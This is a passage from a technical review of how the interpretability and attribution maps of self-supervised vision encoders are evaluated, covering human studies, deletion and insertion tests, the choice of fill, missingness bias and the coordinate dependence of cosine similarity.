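People could predict the features of ViT-B, the label-trained encoder that matches the other four in size, better than those of any other encoder. Colin and colleagues conclude that self-supervised and image-text encoders are consistently less interpretable than label-trained counterparts of the same size. The evidence is solid for DINOv2, which trails ViT-B by 15 points under RISE and 9 under HSIC. It is much weaker for DINOv3, whose gap shrinks from 6.4 points under RISE to 1.4 under HSIC, where it also overtakes ViT-S. RISE also produced the heatmaps that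 participants studied before they clicked, so scoring with RISE may partly reward them for learning patterns specific to that method.

Even this test depends on an attribution method being right. A click counts as correct if it agrees with a heatmap, and nobody has independent proof that the heatmap shows where the feature is active. That is acceptable for comparing encoders if the method works equally well on all of them, but it would be circular for testing attribution methods. Colin and colleagues also chose the features by their weight in an ImageNet classification, which may have favoured the encoders trained with labels.

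In a second task, participants described a feature in a sentence instead of clicking, and a separate image-text model measured how well the sentence fitted the image regions that activated the feature most. The median score was 0.273 for ViT-B, 0.260 for DINOv3 and 0.259 for DINOv2, compared with 0.19 for chance. Different people's descriptions of the same feature also resembled each other more for ViT-B (0.519) than for DINOv3 (0.458) or DINOv2 (0.433). These results support the ranking from the click task, at least for encoders of this size, and the two tasks are prone to different kinds of error.

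Participants also rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, although its features were the hardest to locate. This counts against relying on preference alone, since people can feel that they understand a feature and still be wrong.

The reason some encoders are easier to predict is less certain. Colin and colleagues found that scores rise with how concentrated the features' heatmaps are (a rank correlation of 0.91), but found no significant relation to accuracy on ImageNet (−0.48). With six encoders, −0.48 is compatible with a strong relation or with none. In a shorter paper on the same kind of test, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) emphasise that features are also easier to predict in encoders whose measure of similarity matches people's broad categories,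 such as animals as against plants. Agreement on fine visual detail has no such relation to predictability.

### Whether groupings match human concepts

Two earlier measures, learnability and describability, examine which images an encoder groups together rather than pixels. In 2020, Laina and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into 3,000 clusters for each of two self-supervised methods, SeLa and MoCo. Participants saw ten images from one cluster and chose which of two new images belonged with them. A cluster's learnability is the average success rate. Describability is measured the same way, except that participants saw a short sentence, such as "low quality photo", instead of the ten images.

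When the wrong image came from a random other cluster, people chose correctly at least about 94% of the time, except for the clusters that matched ImageNet's categories least. When it came from the most similar other cluster, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%, so the result depends heavily on how the wrong image is chosen. Many clusters that people learned easily did not correspond to a single ImageNet label. SeLa, for instance, separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball. Written descriptions worked nearly as well as examples, and for the most mixed SeLa clusters they worked better (84% against 72%), because a sentence can state what the images have in common.

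The test assumes that clusters summarise a representation well and that 3,000 is a sensible number of them. ImageNet has only 1,000 categories, so some neighbouring clusters may differ in ways that matter little, both to people and in the encoder's representation.

Reverse probing, the 2022 method, replaces the participants with labels and can therefore cover far more encoders. It turns the linear probe around: a linear model predicts the cluster of an image from a list of concepts present in it, including objects, scenes, materials and textures. The measure is the mutual information between the clusters $c$ and the concepts $y$,

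$$I(c, y) = H(c) - H(c \mid y)$$

where $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about an image's cluster and $H(c \mid y)$ the uncertainty that remains once one knows its concepts. The prediction error of the linear model gives an upper limit for the second term, so the method tends to underestimate the information. Because the model uses all the concepts at once, it can recognise a cluster of red apples even if the encoder has no separate direction for "red".

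Laina and colleagues report the information on a normalised scale, where 100 means the concepts fully determine the cluster. The best self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders reached about 71.5, and the encoder trained with labels reached 83.2. This difference is in the same direction as in Colin and colleagues' results, but the comparison is biased towards the encoder trained with labels, because ImageNet's categories were both its training target and part of the list of concepts.

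The method's main assumption is that the list of concepts is complete. A cluster that makes sense to people but has no name on the list counts as uninterpretable. Most of the other concept labels also came from automatic classifiers, whose errors affect the result. A high score shows that the listed concepts can explain how an encoder groups images, but not which part of an image determined its group, so it can't replace a test of attribution maps.

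## Removing parts of the input and measuring the change in the representation

If an attribution map is accurate, hiding the pixels with the highest scores should change the encoder's representation more than hiding other pixels. Deletion and insertion tests check this by comparing the encoder's output for an altered image with its output for the original, so they need no annotations or labels.

### The procedure

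A deletion test takes an encoder $f$, an image $x$ and an attribution map, and runs as follows.

1. Compute the representation $h = f(x)$ of the original image and store it.
2. Sort the pixels from the highest score in the map to the lowest.
3. Choose a fill $\bar{x}$, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the photograph.
4. Replace the top $M$ pixels with the fill. If $m$ is 0 at these pixels and 1 elsewhere, the altered image is $x_M = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \bar{x}$.
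5. Compute $f(x_M)$ and record its similarity to the original, for example $s(M) = \cos(h, f(x_M))$.
6. Increase $M$ and repeat until only the fill remains. Then plot the similarity against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

With a good map, the similarity falls early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from the fill alone and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Some researchers record the distance $\lVert h - f(x_M) \rVert$ instead of the similarity, which reverses both rules.

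Suppose we remove pixels from the photograph of the two birds in steps of 25%. If we follow the map's order, the similarity goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. In random order, it goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The areas under these curves are 0.40 and 0.65, and smaller is better, so the map does better than chance. Both curves begin at 1 and end at 0.2 because the first and last images are the same for every map. The end point depends only on the encoder, the photograph and the fill. If it were 0.8, most maps would get similar areas, even if they ranked the pixels very differently.

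Restoring the top 30% of the pixels gives the same image as removing the bottom 70%. An insertion curve is therefore the deletion curve of the reversed ranking, read from right to left. Deletion tests whether the top pixels are necessary for the representation, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. Papers use these names inconsistently. Trędowicz and colleagues report two "deletion" scores, one for removing the most important pixels first, where lower is better, and one for removing the least important first, where higher is better.

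### Three encoders

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran a deletion test on three encoders. Two came from autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce an input from a compressed version of it. One was trained on noisy copies of MNIST handwritten digits and compressed each digit to four numbers. The other compressed ECG5000 heartbeats, each a series of 140 measurements. The third was a SimCLR network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each test input, they replaced the $M$ most important pixels or time steps with a fill and measured the distance between the old and new representations.

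The distance between the original and masked representations rose steeply over the first few masked features and more slowly after that. On all three encoders, masking the top-ranked features moved the representation much further than masking random ones. This is good evidence that the maps contain information about the encoder, because random pixels are scattered over the whole image and masking them already does a lot of damage.

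Integrated Gradients did best on each encoder, but the test may have favored it. The method needs a reference image, and the paper uses the same symbol for that image and for the fill that replaces removed parts of the input. If the two were the same, Integrated Gradients estimated the effect of the exact replacement the test made. The plain gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, so it would have been at a disadvantage.

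The score is also close to what all of these methods were explaining. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x_M) \rVert^2 = \lVert f(x) \rVert^2 + \lVert f(x_M) \rVert^2 - 2\langle f(x), f(x_M) \rangle$$

and the inner product at the end is the explanation target of label-free importance. Unless the length of $f(x_M)$ changes a great deal, a map that finds the pixels with the most effect on its own target will also do well in the test.

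### Scoring a method by its own target

Tests on representations often score an explanation with the same measure used to produce it. NEM-U trains its masks to preserve cosine similarity, and Møller and colleagues then score them by cosine similarity. Lin and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on COCOA, using a blurred copy of the image to fill the removed regions. One of their scores was COCOA's own explanation target, computed with the same corpus and foil that they had used to make the maps. COCOA did best on this score with every attribution method, encoder and dataset. Lin and colleagues call the test an important sanity check but the result "perhaps unsurprising".

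Such a test can still show whether a method computes what it was designed to compute. A sampling method may use too few masks, an optimiser may get stuck, and a gradient may not predict the effect of large changes. A map made from the plain gradient of the cosine similarity, which is zero at every pixel, would do no better than chance. NEM-U's mask network also has to work on photographs that were not in its training data.

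Beating a method that has a different target means much less. If RELAX and COCOA highlight different parts of the bird photograph, each would probably do better when scored on its own target, which wouldn't show that the other's map was wrong.

To avoid judging their SEAMS masks only by the network they were tuned to, Trędowicz and colleagues also scored them on a second network. They kept the top 10% of pixels, filled in the rest by interpolating between them, and measured the probability of the correct class. Masks made for a transformer gave an average probability of 58.8% on that transformer and 53.6% on the second network, which was convolutional. Integrated Gradients gave 28.3% and 28.1%, so SEAMS's lead over it is not just a result of tuning the masks to one network. However, randomly scattered pixels gave 51.6% and 43.9%, so SEAMS's lead over random selection was much smaller.

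Scoring on a second network also shifts the test away from the model that the map is supposed to explain. In the same paper, SEAMS masks for these two networks shared fewer than 15% of the pixels that either mask selected, compared with 52% to 62% for repeated runs on one network. If the two networks rely on different evidence, a mask that is faithful to one should lose some of its score on the other. A good score on the second network shows that the region contains useful content, but the first network may not have relied on that content.

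### When the rest of the image does just as well

Even without circularity, a high similarity can be misleading. Møller and colleagues compared several ways of hiding part of an image. The table lists the average cosine similarity to the original representation on VOC, then the average mask value, which is roughly the visible share of the image.

| Encoder | NEM-U region | Everything else | U-RELAX mask | Random half of the pixels |
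|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.50 |
| DINO | 0.93 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.69 / 0.50 |
| SwAV | 0.90 / 0.23 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.78 / 0.50 |
| SimCLR | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.93 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.50 |

For SimCLR, the region's 0.90 is well above the 0.68 for random pixels but slightly below the 0.93 for everything outside the region. The region is therefore nearly sufficient for the representation but hardly necessary for it, so NEM-U would do well on an insertion test and badly on a deletion test.

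One possible reason is redundancy. If the large bird and the leaves each contain enough information to determine the direction of the representation, hiding only one of them changes it little. Identifying the bird as important therefore barely improves a map's score on a deletion test until the leaves are hidden too.

Another reason is area, although DINO's low figure already suggested that area is not the whole reason. The encoder trained with labels is a closer comparison to SimCLR. Its "everything else" is nearly as large (0.75 against 0.79) but gives only 0.82.

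The random pixels are a poor control for a compact mask. Removing about every second pixel destroys textures across the whole image, while keeping a compact region leaves the textures inside it intact. A random half can therefore do worse than a well-placed fifth for reasons that have little to do with importance. In the SEAMS test above, the order was reversed, with scattered pixels giving 51.6% and a compact box in the centre of the image only 13.5%. The program in that test filled the gaps by interpolation, which can rebuild most of a picture from evenly scattered pixels. A random region of the same size and shape as the compact mask would be a fairer control.

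The intermediate values in NEM-U's masks add to the difficulty because they fade pixels instead of hiding them. An average mask value of 0.21 could leave a fifth of the image clearly visible, all of it faintly visible, or something in between. If a mask had many intermediate values, the images showing the "region" and "everything else" would both resemble the original. Unrelated images can also have a high cosine similarity, depending on where the origin of the representation space lies, so a similarity of 0.90 does not necessarily mean that two representations are close.

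### Dividing by the size of the mask

Møller and colleagues know that large masks have an advantage, so their faithfulness score divides the similarity by the average mask value:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\cos\big(f(x), f(x \odot m)\big)}{\text{average of } m}$$

For SimCLR on VOC this gives 0.90/0.21, or about 4.3. On COCO the masks are smaller (0.06) and preserve less of the representation (a similarity of 0.82), yet the score is more than three times as high, at about 13.7. The paper prints 14.09, a difference that rounding can explain.

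The unmasked image, which preserves the representation perfectly, scores 1. Halving the visible area raises the score whenever the similarity falls by less than half. Suppose the representation of the fill alone has a similarity of 0.3 to that of the original image, which can easily happen with encoders whose outputs are never negative. A mask that shows 1% of the image would then score around 30, and one that shows 0.1% around 300. The score has no upper limit and is highest for masks that show almost nothing.

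Fading the whole picture can raise the score just as effectively. A mask with the value 0.1 at every pixel shows the picture at a tenth of its strength. If the similarity stays at 0.8, the mask scores 8 even though it selects no part of the picture. This may have helped U-RELAX, which has the highest score for the encoder trained with labels and for DINO. U-RELAX usually keeps about half of the pixels, so an average mask value of 0.20 suggests that it faded the pixels it kept to about 40%.

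The division can also hide a good result. For DINO on VOC, NEM-U's masks preserve the representation better than any of the others, but its score of 2.38 ranks third, below the 2.48 of a version of RELAX with a cut-off. This contradicts Møller and colleagues' statement that NEM-U always has the highest or second-highest score. Comparing methods with the same share of the image visible, and with every pixel either fully shown or fully hidden, would avoid these problems. An insertion curve makes this comparison at every step.

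Møller and colleagues have doubts about deletion and insertion curves for representations. They think that distances in such a high-dimensional space may mislead, and that the mismatch between rankings and unordered masks affects these curves too. They consider their own score less affected by these problems, but it relies on similarity in the same space, which may also mislead.

### The choice of fill

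No encoder has an input that means "nothing here", so whatever replaces a removed region is itself image content that the encoder responds to. Trędowicz and colleagues measured this effect with ten SEAMS masks made to preserve the class token of a vision transformer (apparently one trained with labels). The average similarity between the masked and original images was 0.740 with grey outside the mask and 0.918 with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph there, using the same masks, images and network.

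The gap between the two figures has two possible explanations. Grey fill may disrupt the network's representation, so that 0.740 understates what the mask preserves, or the blurred copy may reveal the colours and layout of the hidden part, so that 0.918 overstates it. The program also optimised the masks with blur in the fill, which favours the higher figure. Trędowicz and colleagues accept that the gap shows how far the masks rely on the blurred context, and they treat the grey figures as conservative. Measuring the similarity of the blurred photograph with no mask would help separate the two explanations, because if it were already 0.8, the mask would have contributed very little.

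The way removed pixels are filled in can also change which method performs better. In another of their tests, they removed the least important pixels first and used class probability as the score. When they filled the removed pixels with the average colour, SEAMS scored 68.1 and Integrated Gradients 54.0. When they used interpolation instead, on the same images and with the same maps, SEAMS scored 80.2 and Integrated Gradients 83.1.

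Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied this effect systematically, also on classifiers. They ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with 11 fills, including noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept only some of the original's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much between fills that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the fill.

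They show that this happens even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose one pixel has value 0.1 and weight 5, and another has value 0.9 and weight 1. Replacing them with zero changes the output by 0.5 and 0.9, so the second pixel is more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 2.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first pixel is more important. Methods that take the pixel's value into account, such as Integrated Gradients or gradient times input, are therefore best when pixels are replaced with zero, while the plain gradient is best when noise is added. The argument also applies to a linear encoder if we replace the weight with the length of the vector by which each pixel moves the representation. It is another reason to doubt that Integrated Gradients would still win Crabbé and van der Schaar's test if the removed pixels were filled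 in differently.

Picard and colleagues argue that the stability of insertion tests is misleading. The ranking barely changed with the fill, which made these tests look more reliable, but the scores came mostly from images that were unusual for the network. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's representation space. About 80% of the insertion score came from very unusual images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. An insertion test starts with only fill, so maps score well mostly by quickly making the image more familiar to the network.

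A good fill should remove information and still leave an image that the network can process normally. None of the 11 fills did both, and those that removed information better produced more unusual images. Generating realistic content for the gap does not solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A deletion test would remove the snow first, and an image generator would fill the gap with more snow. Similarly, if an encoder recognised the bird photograph by its leaves, the generator would replace them with more leaves, and the test would not show that the encoder relied on them.

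They propose a fill that depends on the network but not on the photograph. A program searches for an image that makes every activation in the network's second-to-last layer zero. To keep the image fairly natural, it fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the average over the dataset and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2$$

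Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer, $r$ holds the fixed strengths, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into pixels. On their two measures, this fill gave a better compromise than existing fills.

Since $f_\ell$ is an encoder, the method would be easy to apply to a self-supervised model, but it would have two weaknesses. First, zero means "no evidence" in a classifier, because a last layer that receives only zeros outputs just its biases, but zero is just another point in the representation space when no classifier follows. Second, the cosine similarity between a vector and zero is undefined, so the end of a deletion curve would depend on tiny residual activations. A distance would be a safer score with this fill.

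The values used to fill hidden regions also affect the methods that produce the maps. When Møller and colleagues retrained NEM-U with random noise as the fill instead of zero, relevance mass on VOC fell from 0.823 to 0.503 for the encoder trained with labels but rose slightly for SimCLR, from 0.710 to 0.751. An evaluator who changes the fill in a test may therefore need to change it in the methods too, or the test will favour methods that already use the same fill.

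### Missingness bias

Hiding parts of the input pushes a model's outputs in a particular direction. This systematic error, called *missingness bias*, does more harm than random error from unfamiliar inputs would. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain-scan classifier that correctly reports a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the classifier's answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An attribution method or a deletion test would therefore score the irrelevant parts as important.

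They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked inputs and on complete ones:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{class frequencies, masked} \,\big\Vert\, \text{class frequencies, complete}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of frequencies are equal. If a classifier predicts "healthy" for 50% of the complete scans and 80% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.19.

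Sridhar and colleagues' remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its output scores $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete one. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each amount. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the whole model did. They conclude that the bias is often superficial rather than a deep flaw in what the model has learned.

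An encoder has no class frequencies, but it could have the same bias. Black patches might push all representations in a common direction, and a deletion test would then partly measure the amount of black in the image. The simplest correction would be to mask many images at random, measure the average shift for each amount of masking, and subtract it. A full linear correction for 2,048 components would have about 4.2 million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that MCal can overfit when there are many outputs. A correction that learns to recover the complete image's representation from the masked one may also hide the loss of information that the test is supposed to detect.

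### Encoders trained on masked images

Masked autoencoders seem well placed to avoid these problems because they are trained on incomplete images. In the design of He and colleagues, the encoder receives only the visible patches, with nothing in place of the others. A tester can likewise leave patches out without having to choose a fill. For a map that scores individual pixels, the tester would first have to sum the scores within each patch.

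Training encoders on masked images probably solves only part of the problem that deletion tests create inputs unlike the training data. Deletion tests remove whole objects, which the random masking used in training almost never does. Masked training also trains the encoder to infer hidden content from what remains. Removing a bird's head from a photo may then change the representation very little, because the body and the branch make a head easy to predict. This worsens the redundancy that already makes deletion tests hard to interpret. If the tester paints patches black instead of leaving them out, the encoder also receives something it did not see in training.

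The nearest evidence comes from classifiers, which Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned on inputs with each patch masked at a probability of one half. This left less bias on brain scans than any other approach they tried (0.0007), but some remained on chest X-rays (0.027) and tissue images (0.022). They also used random masks to measure the bias, so these figures may understate it for masks that follow an attribution map.

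SimCLR and similar methods train on crops, so cropping removes part of a picture while keeping the input similar to the training data. A tester could compare crops that contain the top-ranked region with crops that leave it out. This would work for one compact region near an edge, but not for scattered pixels or an object in the middle of the picture.

### Masks that carry information in their shape

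When a network learns to generate masks, the mask itself can reveal the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train two networks together. A selector chooses a few pixels, and a predictor predicts the class from those pixels alone. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel.

One pixel of a handwritten digit contains almost no information about which digit it is. But the selector receives the whole image, so it can recognise a 3 and then choose a pixel in a position that the predictor has learned to associate with 3. Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy for such a pair whenever the image determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and training penalises each extra pixel. The resulting mask looks like a very concise explanation but does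 not show which parts of the image identify the digit.

The same flaw can make a mask omit an important variable. In one artificial dataset, the sign of one variable determines which of two groups of other variables affects the outcome. The selector can choose the right group and omit the first variable, because the choice of group already reveals that variable's sign. L2X included this variable in only 24% of cases.

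Existing checks do not catch the problem reliably. Running the original classifier on the masked image brings back the unfamiliar inputs. Training a new classifier on the chosen masks avoids this, but the new classifier can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, an evaluator that trains on randomly masked inputs. For each training image, the program keeps or hides each pixel with equal probability, without looking at the image, and the evaluator $q$ learns to predict the class $y$ by maximising

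$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q\big(y \mid m(x, r)\big)\big]$$

where $r$ is the random mask and $m(x,r)$ the masked image. Since the masks have nothing to do with the images, their shapes carry no information, and the evaluator has no code to learn. Masked inputs are also familiar to it. With EVAL-X as the judge, the accuracy of L2X's single pixel fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the level of guessing. REAL-X, their own method, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%, though it trains its masks against a predictor of the same kind as the evaluator, which gives it an advantage.

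NEM-U and SEAMS are less exposed than L2X because they keep the encoder frozen, so it can't learn a private code. But a frozen encoder still responds to shapes. If a mask cuts out the outline of a bird and shows only a patch of leaves inside it, the encoder receives a bird-shaped object, and the representation may stay close to the original. The reverse mask leaves a bird-shaped hole, which may partly explain why "everything else" did so well in the NEM-U table. SEAMS also adjusts its mask to the encoder over 2,000 steps for each image, which gives it many chances to find patterns that happen to produce the right output. The random shifts and rotations in its training make this harder but don't rule it out.

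EVAL-X would carry over to representations with a change of target. Instead of a class, the evaluator $g$ would learn to predict the representation of the complete image from a randomly masked copy:

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\lVert g(m(x,r)) - f(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

A perfectly trained $g$ would output the average representation of all images that agree with the visible part. If that part determined the representation completely, the error would be zero. To score an explanation, one would show $g$ only the selected region and measure the error. One would again have to compare methods at equal region sizes.

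If the random masks kept each pixel with a probability of one half, between 49% and 51% of a 224 by 224 image would almost always be visible, because it has about 50,000 pixels. The evaluator would never receive a compact region covering a fifth of the image during training, so its output for such a region would again be unreliable. Drawing the visible share at random first and using blocks of different sizes would be better. The argument would still hold, since it only requires the mask to be independent of the image.

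Such an evaluator measures how well a region predicts the representation, not how much the encoder used that region. If leaves appear in nearly all photographs of birds, $g$ can learn to predict a typical bird representation from leaves alone. A map that highlighted the leaves would then score well even if the encoder ignored them.

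## What similarity between representations can and cannot show

Deletion tests on representations compare vectors by cosine similarity or Euclidean distance, and both measures depend on the scale of each axis. Training often doesn't determine that scale. In SimCLR, for example, stretching one component of the representation doesn't change the loss if the projection head's input weights for that component shrink to match. But stretching does change similarities between representations, so it can change which part of an image looks important.

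### One representation in three sets of coordinates

Suppose a toy encoder gives the bird photograph the representation (1, 1). Hiding region A, the large bird, gives (1, 0), and hiding region B, the leaves, gives (0, 1). Both altered vectors have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, to the original, so the two regions would get the same importance score in a deletion test.

If we multiply the first component of every representation by 3, the photograph becomes (3, 1), the version without A becomes (3, 0), and the version without B stays at (0, 1). The photograph's similarities to these two versions are now $3/\sqrt{10}$ and $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95 and 0.32, so the leaves look far more important than the bird. Dividing the first component by 3 instead swaps the two values, and the bird looks more important.

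Neither the stretch nor the shrinking changes the information available to linear classifiers, because every linear classifier on the original representation has a counterpart that gives the same scores after either change. For example, a classifier that computes $2h_1 + h_2$ gives the intact photograph a score of 3, the version without A a score of 2, and the version without B a score of 1. A classifier with weights 2/3 and 1 gives the same scores after the stretch, and one with weights 6 and 1 does so after the shrinking.

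| Value with A hidden / with B hidden | Original | First axis × 3 | First axis ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the photograph | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.95 / 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.95 |
| Euclidean distance from the photograph | 1 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 0.33 |
| Classifier score (3 for the intact photograph) | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |

With a stretch of $s$, the two cosines are $s/\sqrt{s^2+1}$ and $1/\sqrt{s^2+1}$, so they are equal only when $s = 1$. Some findings hold under every change of coordinates. If hiding a region leaves the representation unchanged, the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0 in any coordinates. If hiding one region moves the representation twice as far as hiding another, and in the same direction, its distance is larger in any coordinates. But when the two changes point in different directions, some invertible change of coordinates reverses their order by distance.

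### Gauge freedom

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, makes the general argument for any representation $h$ that feeds a linear layer with weights $W$. For any invertible matrix $D$,

$$\tilde{h} = Dh, \qquad \tilde{W} = WD^{-1} \qquad \Rightarrow \qquad \tilde{W}\tilde{h} = Wh$$

Gauge freedom is a term from physics for a change in the description of a system that alters nothing observable. Here the network's output is what one observes, and it stays the same. The cosine similarity of two representations $u$ and $v$, however, is now that of their stretched versions:

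$$\cos(Du, Dv) = \frac{\langle Du, Dv\rangle}{\lVert Du\rVert\,\lVert Dv\rVert}, \qquad \langle Du, Dv\rangle = u^\top G v \ \text{ with } \ G = D^\top D$$

The matrix $G$ determines how much each direction counts. Ordinary cosine similarity uses the identity matrix for $G$, which is also a choice. $D$ preserves all the similarities only if it rotates or reflects the space and scales every axis equally.

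To show the size of the effect, Cain trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, applied a matrix $D$ to a hidden layer, and adjusted the classifier's weights to compensate. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of images changed by 0.13 on average for the digits and by 0.05 for CIFAR-10. For comparison, Møller and colleagues measured similarities for SimCLR with only the NEM-U region visible and with only the rest visible, and the two values differ by 0.03.

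Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The average overlap, measured as the number of images in both lists divided by the number in either, was 0.72 in both experiments. This corresponds to fewer than two changed neighbours in ten, because two lists of ten that share eight images have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. Cain's estimate that about 28% of the neighbours changed is therefore too high. A stronger matrix, whose largest stretch was 20 times its smallest, changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the CIFAR-10 images.

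Cain used small classifiers and chose the matrices. The experiments show that a network's predictions do not determine the similarities between its representations, but not that two training runs would produce very different similarities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, cite proofs that also support the first point. Under certain conditions, identical output probabilities determine a model's representations only up to an invertible linear map.

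*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows a case where the training objective does not fix the scale of the learned vectors. The models are linear recommenders, which predict a user's interest in an item by the inner product of a user vector and an item vector. Under one common form of regularisation, stretching the item vectors and shrinking the user vectors to match gives an equally good solution. In the simplest version of the model, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of exactly zero, and another gives quite different values, though both make identical predictions. A second form of regularisation penalises the two sets of vectors separately, much as weight decay does in deep networks, and allows only one scale. Steck and colleagues leave open whether that scale gives the best similarities.

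SimCLR's loss similarly does not determine the scale of the representation. Changing weights in the last stage of a ResNet-50 encoder can produce a stretched representation exactly, and the projection head can undo the stretch, so the loss is the same for both versions. The scale therefore depends on weight decay and the path of the optimiser, neither of which has an obvious connection to which regions of an image matter.

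### The symmetries of label-free importance

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that label-free importance stays the same when the representation space is rotated or reflected, or when its axes are swapped. In the example, rotating the space by 45 degrees turns (1, 1) into (0, 1.41) and (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), and their inner product is still 1.

The result does not cover stretches or shears (which slant the axes). In the original coordinates, the photograph's inner product with itself is 2, and hiding either region lowers it to 1. After the stretch by 3, the inner product is 10, and hiding the bird lowers it to 9, while hiding the leaves lowers it to 1. Scaling all axes equally leaves the ranking intact, since doubling them, for example, multiplies every score by four. Adding a constant vector $t$ to every representation can change the ranking, because it adds a term $\langle t, f(\tilde{x})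 \rangle$ to the explanation target, whereas a linear classifier would absorb the shift into its bias.

Crabbé and van der Schaar start from an inner product and ask which transformations preserve it, so their theorem doesn't determine which inner product to use. Their definition allows any inner product, including $u^\top G v$ with any $G$ of the form above. Completeness holds for every choice, and each choice has its own set of rotations that leave the scores unchanged.

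For many encoders, the theorem also covers the less relevant transformations. A ResNet-50's outputs are never negative, and most rotations would make some of them negative, so training could not have produced the rotated version, though it could have produced the stretched one.

### The loss and the projection head

A common defence of cosine similarity is that self-supervised models train with it. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (Lee, 2025), for instance, assumes cosine similarity and unit-length representations "based on common practice". *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) uses this defence to answer Steck and colleagues. If the loss scales every vector to length one before comparing them, stretching some dimensions more than others changes the angles and therefore the loss, so training no longer leaves the stretch arbitrary.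 Scaling the vectors to length one only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already affected their directions.

Bouhsine proposes a general rule: a distance is meaningful only if the training loss rules out the changes of coordinates that would alter it. The rule seems sound, but he then lists SimCLR among the methods that satisfy it. SimCLR normalises $z$, the output of the projection head $g$, and users keep $h$, the encoder's output. *A Framework For Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning And Designing A New Approach* (2020) describes the head and the cosine together as a "parametrized similarity measure" on the encoder's output. For two views, the loss constrains

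$$\cos\big(g(h_1), g(h_2)\big), \quad \text{not} \quad \cos(h_1, h_2)$$

RELAX, COCOA and NEM-U use the cosine similarity of encoder outputs. By Bouhsine's own rule, SimCLR's loss does not justify this measure, because the projection head can undo a stretch of $h$. The defence fails more clearly for masked autoencoders, whose loss compares pixels. It works better for CLIP, whose users usually keep the normalised vectors that the loss compares.

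Cosine similarity measured after the projection head would match the loss, but it would explain the head's output, $z$, rather than its input, $h$. Chen and colleagues found that linear classifiers were more than 10 percentage points more accurate on $h$ than on $z$. They suspect that the head removes information because training pushes $z$ to be the same for all altered versions of a photograph. If a later classifier relies on colour, a map based on $z$ could miss the regions that provide that colour.

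The two vectors also differ in what makes images similar. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, cut single objects out of photographs and compared their representations layer by layer. In the encoder, objects of the same category had the most similar representations. For DINO, objects were correctly matched to another of their category 92.9% of the time with the encoder's output and 86.0% with the last layer of the head they tested.

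Inside the head, the representations of objects that often appear together, such as forks and food, became more similar. The rank correlation between how similar DINO's representations of two objects are and how often the objects appear together in COCO photographs rose from 0.09 in the encoder to 0.33 in the middle of the head, then fell to 0.14 in a later layer. If birds and branches often appear in the same photograph, hiding the bird and leaving the branch may therefore change the head's output less than the encoder's.

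### Direction and length

Wickstrøm and colleagues give two further reasons for using cosine similarity in RELAX. According to earlier work they cite, a vector's direction carries the meaning rather than its length. Cosine similarity also has no settings to tune, which is useful when there are no labels.

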